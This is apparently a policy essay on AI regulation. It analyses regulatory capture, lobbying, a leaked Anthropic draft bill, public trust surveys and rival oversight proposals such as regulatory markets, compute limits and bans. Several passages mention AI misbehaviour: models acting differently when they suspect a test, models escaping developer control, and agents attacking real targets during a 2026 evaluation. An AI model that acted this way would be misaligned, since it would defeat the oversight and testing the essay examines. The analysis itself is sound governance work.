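The numbers show how many interviewees mentioned a channel, not how well it works. The interviewer showed them a list of channels before asking which mattered, and this may have influenced their answers. Wei and colleagues report that most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. People who disagree about what the public interest requires will also disagree about which laws are evidence of capture.

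### What news stories and public comments show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from bribery and lobbying to exaggerating what AI can do. They based the list on earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions of the news, then looked for the mechanisms in 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers shared news, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

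They found 249 instances. The most common category was influence on research and public debate, followed by breaking or evading laws, such as those on copyright, privacy and competition.

Two researchers read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They settled their differences by discussion, so a different team could have reached quite different totals.

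The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the forum but in only about two of the 75 from Reuters. Companies were surely lobbying throughout, but the news seldom covers routine lobbying or a regulator quietly turning down a company's request.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how often capture occurs. They found at least one mechanism of capture in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles (85%), but this does not mean that industry has captured 85% of AI policy. Some mechanisms, such as complaining that rules are unfair, may have no effect on policy, and the complaints may be justified.

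The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, and a rarer one was that lawmakers do not understand the technology. The expertise gap is real, but companies can also cite it against rules that officials do understand, such as a duty to report accidents.

Public comments are more direct evidence of what companies tell officials. American agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before adopting it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI.

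Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other kind of organisation. This counts against the idea that companies are overwhelming officials with technical evidence, since their comments should then cite the most sources. In comments of the same length, government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, so some of the industry's evidence may reach officials through them.

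This is evidence against one form of capture in one channel. Citations show what officials received but not what persuaded them. Companies can also share their best information only in private meetings or withhold it. Tran and colleagues also describe a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments partly to protect a rule in court.

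### Money and jobs

According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of American lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In the same year, 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI were with industry. American disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

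Election spending is larger. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules. These figures are from February and are not final totals. Anthropic's donation was twice the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing centre, and Leading the Future's planned spending was more than 12 times that budget.

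Industry money therefore supports both sides, though far more of the money described here goes to support lighter rules. Its effect is hard to determine because donors tend to choose candidates who already agree with them. A donation can still change policy by helping such a candidate win.

People also move between government and industry. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases in the articles they studied, six of them American. In four cases, an official still owned part of a company while in office. In one well-known example, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the French developer Mistral and a shareholder in it. He then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

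Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI Security Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. The government's appointments watchdog barred him from lobbying ministers for the companies until two years after he left office, and Sunak said he would give the pay to charity. The next month, The New York Times reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, had kept at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI, personally or through his firm. Sacks, who had received ethics waivers from the White House, disputed the article.

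None of these cases shows that a job or investment changed a decision. Economists could detect favouritism among patent examiners because each examiner had ruled on many applications, but a prime minister makes too few comparable decisions for such a test.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly called on Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones (Quartz, 2026). In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices.

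According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

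Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators would need no licence and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluator's. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available.

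The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on developers' security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

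*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, that the risk threshold came from California law, and that the company would revise the section on state laws. He defended the court's role, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

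Mowshowitz replies that AI mistakes may be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. He adds that the government has already done something like this informally with Claude Fable 5, and that a formal power would be easier to challenge.

The rule on payment would not stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, a weakness that Gujarat's old audit system shared. The word "imminent" could also cause trouble, because a regulator might have good reason to think a model is dangerous without being able to show when the harm would happen, especially if the model behaves differently when tested.

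The draft shows how a company can publicly support regulation while privately proposing terms that leave the burden of proof with the government. It is not a case of capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, because Congress has not passed it. The draft may also have affected other legislation. In October, Newsquawk relayed a report by the news site Punchbowl that three senators had been close to proposing an AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. People know about this draft only because someone leaked it, and other companies' private proposals may be better or worse.

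### When a charge of capture misleads

Some industry influence is useful. An official who refused to talk to developers would not know which tests are practical or what a new model can do. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study recalled a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government experts on cybercrime, who gave Congress very helpful information mixed with points that suited the company. Officials need a way to separate the two, such as checking the company's claims with a competitor or an independent specialist.

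Companies also accuse others of regulatory capture when it suits them. If a large developer supports licensing, an investor in its smaller rivals can call the proposal an attempt to shut them out. The accusation may be true, but the investor also profits if the proposal fails. Wei and colleagues point to Boston, where talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulating taxis and similar services. *Law Proofing the Future* uses the risk of capture to argue against hasty AI regulation. The risk is a reason to design a regulator carefully, but a decision not to regulate can also result from industry lobbying.

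A ban on later industry jobs would not prevent political interference. Critics fear, for example, that the White House could suppress the US testing centre's findings. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish results might help. Politicians can also use a regulator against a company they dislike. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft but describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch", which makes its wish for a strong court easier to understand.

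### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively. It put the same question to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence, and they thought little better of companies:

| Little or no confidence in | Public | AI experts |
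| --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Pew found its experts mainly among people who had presented work at AI conferences, so they do not represent everyone in the field. About 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

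Distrust of the government did not make people want less regulation. In the same survey, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Birhane and colleagues also cite a British survey of about 3,500 people, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran in late 2024. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation.

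Americans seem to prefer independent testers. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 72% said independent experts should test the safety of AI systems, well above the shares who chose the government or the companies. But respondents may not have had in mind experts whom the developer chooses and pays. All these surveys came before the AI break-ins of 2026, which may have changed people's opinions.

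Public trust affects what a regulator can do. A regulator without a reputation like the FDA's may struggle to defend an unpopular decision to delay a useful model. But trust is a poor measure of a regulator's ability, because few people have seen an AI regulator at work. When Pew asked Americans in spring 2025 whether they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats said they did. Both groups were judging the same government, so much of the difference probably reflected their opinion of the president.

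The experts know more about AI, but not necessarily about public agencies. Pew also asked them about the government as a whole, although its agencies differ widely in capacity.

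## The arguments for and against relying on public institutions

Surveys measure whether people trust the government to regulate AI, but people who design AI governance mostly disagree about which parts of the job to give it. Some would rely on existing agencies, while others would create new ones, license private organizations to check AI systems, or ban the most dangerous systems.

Their forecasts also differ. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" shared by many people in AI safety. On this view, AI will automate most AI research within a few years, quickly surpass the best humans at almost every mental task, and transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams notes that each claim is about both the direction of change and its speed. The speed matters more to a public agency, because an agency that needs three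 years to hire and train staff can prepare for a change that takes ten years but not for one that takes two.

### Existing agencies and resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prominent case for ordinary regulation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adapt slowly. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their factories around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, agencies will have time to regulate it where people use it, such as in hospitals and cars.

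They also doubt that "smarter than its regulators" is a useful description. They care more about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained from tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI's help, so the fair comparison would be between a developer with AI and a regulator with AI. They accept that chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests, but they think few real tasks are like chess. Mathematics may now be another exception, since the Lean community certified Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by computer before mathematicians could follow the argument.

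Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that trained people are already close to that limit. If AI clearly beat such teams, it would weaken their claim that few real tasks are like chess, where AI far outperforms people.

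They propose resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. For example, an email that persuades someone to click a link could be marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also want incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and several regulators instead of one.

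Supporters of relying on public institutions cite self-driving cars as their main success story. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival. The same supporters acknowledge social media as a counterexample. When a car crashes, people know whom to blame, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. Existing agencies may therefore cope well only with AI harms that are easy to trace.

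In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a normal technology that normal legal methods can regulate. A general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, and governments regulate the electricity supply as well as the appliances that use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, but the agents in the July 2026 incident at Britain's AI Security Institute attacked real targets during a test, before any sector regulator had a reason to look at them. A defender of resilience could correctly answer that the last line of defence worked, because a human maintainer refused the malicious code, but it's uncomfortable to depend on a volunteer being alert.

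Both have since said more about the limits of their view. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sudden break, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In November, they and a colleague founded a research organisation to study this possibility, among other things. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that institutions are a source of stability but need "serious reforms". They doubt that a break is close because in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

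### Building public capacity in time

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how it would do so, that some government oversight will prove necessary, and that an agency takes years to build.

They would spend almost without limit on preparation, even on a programme with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of working breaks even if success would prevent $20 billion of damage. They want Congress to give the US testing centre a legal basis and more money, and they would create a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

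They believe this would place very little burden on developers. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. The research organisation RAND has since proposed a similar strategy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as investing now to keep options open, including by building regulatory expertise and tools to verify future agreements.

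An agency that takes years to build will be too late if forecasters are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Winter and Bullock would reply that this is a reason to start at once, and some capacity can be built quickly, since Britain's institute hired more than 30 technical researchers in its first year. Winter and Bullock add that people who want stricter rules should also support building government capacity, because it is useful under any policy and a law to build it is more likely to pass soon than stricter rules are.

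A harder problem is deciding when to stop preparing and act. Winter and Bullock would regulate once a risk is clearly intolerable, but that may never become clear if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. They suggest, as one remedy, an "if-then" rule that takes effect automatically when a specified event occurs. Legislators can then agree in advance on when to act, though someone still has to judge whether the event has occurred.

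Critics also fear that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this risk but point out that most of the measures they propose only gather information or recruit people, and they rely on legislatures to supervise the rest.

### Using AI to check AI

A regulator could narrow its expertise gap by using AI. Hadfield expects new methods of oversight to include "AI to regulate AI", and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable systems supervise more capable ones. AI can also read far more than people can. Claude, for example, reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic.

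The most capable tools a regulator could use belong to the companies it inspects. Hadfield notes that outsiders who test a model over the internet can't easily tell whether the developer has changed it since. A regulator using a company's model as an inspector would have the same problem. The regulator could also fall out with its supplier. Winter and Bullock describe how the US Department of War threatened to shut Anthropic out of defence supply chains after a disagreement over a contract. A similar dispute could leave a regulator without its main tool, or make it reluctant to offend its supplier.

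A regulator could instead check a developer's system with a rival's model, but the rival may gain from a harsh report, and both models may have the same blind spots. A third choice is a model with public weights, which the regulator could run on its own computers without anyone's permission. This would make the regulator independent, but the model may be less capable than the systems it has to check.

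The regulator could also test its AI inspector by planting faults. If the inspector finds 90 out of 100, its true success rate on faults of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The test would not show how well the inspector finds faults nobody has thought of.

AI help is therefore safest when a person can check the result. Officials can try to reproduce a fault that an AI inspector reports, even if they could never have found it themselves, but a report that a model is safe gives them nothing to reproduce, so they must trust it.

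### Private checkers with a public licence

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a "regulatory market" in which private firms do most of the checking. The government would set a goal, for instance that a model must not make it easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several competing firms to turn that goal into tests and technical rules. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms and stay in good standing with it.

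The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a partial precedent. It is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, while a government agency approves its rules and supervises it. But FINRA has no competitors. Hadfield wants competition because nobody yet knows how to test AI well, and a market could attract the money and talent to find out.

Competition could also reward leniency, since developers would choose and pay their private regulators. Pollution audits in Gujarat failed under much the same arrangement. Hadfield replies that a lenient firm would risk losing its licence and therefore all its business, and that its income would not depend on politicians. Developers could still capture a private regulator, but Hadfield thinks this is probably no more likely than capture of a public one.

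This reply works only if the government can tell which checkers are lenient. It can do this for self-driving cars by counting crashes, but catastrophes are too rare to count. Suppose a strict checker approves models that each carry a 0.1% risk of disaster, and a lenient one approves models that each carry a 1% risk. If each approves ten models a year, the lenient checker has about a 90% chance of no disaster in its first year and about a 60% chance of none in its first five. Its record would look bad only after a disaster had happened. The government would have to judge the checker's methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield acknowledges that the scheme depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the checkers.

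In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA for frontier AI. The accord they signed on September 29 was weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined this "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

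According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), Trump told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other". American nuclear operators have policed each other with some success, but a public regulator backed them and could close a plant, and the accord includes no equivalent.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but notes that other questions remain open. Such a deal has the advantage of being faster than legislation. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

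Internal controls are weak because a company can remove them. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were dangerous. Shortly before, the company had said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest rating in its own framework. An outside auditor might notice such a change but could not reverse it under a voluntary accord.

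Winter and Bullock support private checking but note that a group of companies has no legal power over a member that leaves. They think it would be reckless to expect every company to keep a voluntary promise when billions of dollars are at stake.

### Rules that need no understanding of the model

Other proposals try to avoid judging models, and the simplest is a limit on computing power. An advanced AI chip from 2024 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of these chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, while eight would take about a century. Inspectors who can find large groups of chips can therefore find large training runs without knowing anything about the resulting models.

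Such limits go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it shows how easily a dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of covered models, so officials would still have to use some judgment.

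In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argues that the process in which AI improves AI with no people involved is a better target for regulation than computing power. Under this proposal, people need not approve every step, but they need enough points at which they can intervene. An inspector could check whether such points exist, but would find it harder to check whether they make a difference, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn, a person who must approve everything tends to do so without scrutiny.

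Registration is a less demanding option. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models before offering them in a country. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but the model wouldn't have to pass any test. Companies that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do for hiring someone without the right to work. If the government suspended a model's registration, customers would have to stop using it.

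The switch would do little about models that a developer uses only internally, since those models have no customers. Someone would also have to decide when to use the switch. But with a register, officials would at least know what exists, and the register's staff would learn about the technology from the disclosures.

Liability law lets the state wait until harm occurs, when a court decides who should pay for it. Winter and Bullock want legislatures to reform this law so that developers take as much care as the public interest requires. Hadfield points out that the victim of an autonomous AI agent may not know whom to sue. Registering agents and linking each to a responsible person or company would help with this problem, but not with a catastrophe whose cost exceeds everything the company owns.

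### Whether a ban needs less capacity or more

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no regulator could make superintelligence safe, because nobody knows how to control its goals. They call for an international ban on building it. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without monitoring, and they would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods.

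In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence is not inevitable and proposes a way to prevent it.

A ban on all training runs above a certain amount of computing power takes less judgment than licensing, because officials don't have to decide whether a particular model is safe or whether it recognised that it was being tested. A ban on "superintelligence" loses this advantage, because someone must decide whether the next model would qualify.

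Finding violations and stopping them would take much more capacity. Inspectors would have to locate secret computing centres as well as declared ones, and nuclear inspectors in Iraq failed to find secret sites. The task would also grow as training methods improved. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a training run that takes a century on eight chips today would take about five months on the same chips in five years' time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, but a state would find it harder to police ideas than data centres. They also accept that governments might have to destroy an illegal data centre in a country that refuses to cooperate.

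Narayanan and Kapoor think that any attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands would require increasingly draconian enforcement and leave society unprepared if the restrictions failed. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier development has "no realistic chance" of becoming law in the near future. Supporters of a ban can reply that political chances change quickly after a shock, and that a difficult policy may still be the only one that works. That reply depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger. If they are, almost any burden of enforcement would be justified. Otherwise, governments would have built an intrusive surveillance system to stop something harmless.

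### When the state fails or becomes the danger

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a stronger state is safer. The economist Samuel Hammond questions this in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays on how AI could upset the balance between governments and everyone else. He expects private groups to adopt AI faster than public agencies, whose procedures were designed for a slower pace. Complaints written with AI have added to the workload of Ireland's data protection regulator, which is a mild example of this problem.

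Justin Bullock developed the idea with Hammond and Séb Krier in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They borrow the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only where state and society are both strong and check each other. AI could push a country out of the corridor by turning the state into either a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control people, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority to companies and other groups with better AI.

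The danger of despotism comes partly from automating the civil service. Human officials can refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press, and a government that replaced them with obedient machines would remove that check. Bullock, Hammond and Krier want people to keep meaningful oversight of automated agencies. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments use only AI systems that would refuse to break the law.

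One can object that the corridor gives a regulator little guidance, because it offers no way to tell whether a country's government has too much power or too little. But it does help distinguish safer powers from more dangerous ones. An agency that becomes very good at testing models gains almost nothing it could use against citizens. Emergency powers to seize a company or rewrite its model are much more dangerous, which is why Winter and Bullock left them out of their proposals. They regard the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic as an apparent abuse, but note that a government might need to take such steps in a real emergency.

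### Compelling and judging

The proposals give the state very different jobs:

| Proposal | Obtain information | Judge it | Make binding decisions | Compel compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing agencies and resilience | Yes, mostly about uses and incidents | Yes, sector by sector | Yes | Yes |
| Radical optionality | Yes, starting now | Yes, with growing expertise | Mostly later | Mostly later |
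| Regulatory markets | Mainly from licensed checkers | Judges the checkers, who judge the models | Sets goals and grants licences | Yes |
| The 2026 US accord | Very little | No | No | No |
| Computing limits and registration | Yes | Little, until it must update a limit or suspend a model | Yes | Yes |
| Liability | Through lawsuits | Courts do, after the harm | Courts do | Yes |
| A ban | Yes, worldwide | Little, if the limit is on computing power | Yes, by treaty | Yes, even against other states |

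Every proposal except the accord needs the state to compel someone. The strongest argument for public institutions is that only they can do this, which is close to true by definition because any body that could lawfully force every company in a country to obey would be a government. Companies can write better safety standards than officials could, but they can't make competitors follow them.

This does not mean that the state can judge AI well. A court can order the demolition of an unsafe building without knowing any engineering, because it can hear from engineers. The state can rely on experts to judge AI in the same way, and most of the table lists methods for doing so. But officials must still decide which experts to believe. If two licensed checkers disagree about a model, officials must know enough to choose between them, or have a rule for cases in which nobody can tell who is right.

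Some decisions about AI also depend on value judgments that technical expertise cannot settle. Suppose every expert agreed that a new model would save 10,000 lives, and that it had a one in 1,000 chance of killing ten million people. The expected number of deaths is also 10,000, so the experts could still disagree about whether to release it. Expertise in AI gives a developer no special right to make that choice for everyone else. Hadfield calls it a "democratic deficit" that companies and industry bodies now decide how much risk is acceptable.

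Legitimacy can count against regulation too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that forecasts of AI catastrophe are such beliefs. But a decision to allow a risky model also rests on a controversial belief, that the risk is small, and the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it either. A legislature can't avoid taking a side, but voters can remove it if they think it chose badly.

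States also know things that companies don't. Winter and Bullock mention intelligence about foreign governments' aims and decades of experience protecting secrets from spies. Such knowledge helps an agency judge threats such as the theft of a model's weights. But secrecy makes the agency's judgment harder to check. Outsiders found the errors in the US government's Clipper chip, for example, only because they could examine a related device.

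Finally, a government owes a duty to the whole public, while a company answers mainly to its shareholders. Winter and Bullock think that attempts to change this through unusual company ownership and control structures have "failed spectacularly". But public bodies can neglect their duty, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did when it hid its test results. An American agency also answers only to American voters, though a model it approves could harm people anywhere. No existing public body has both a duty to all of those people and the power to stop a developer.
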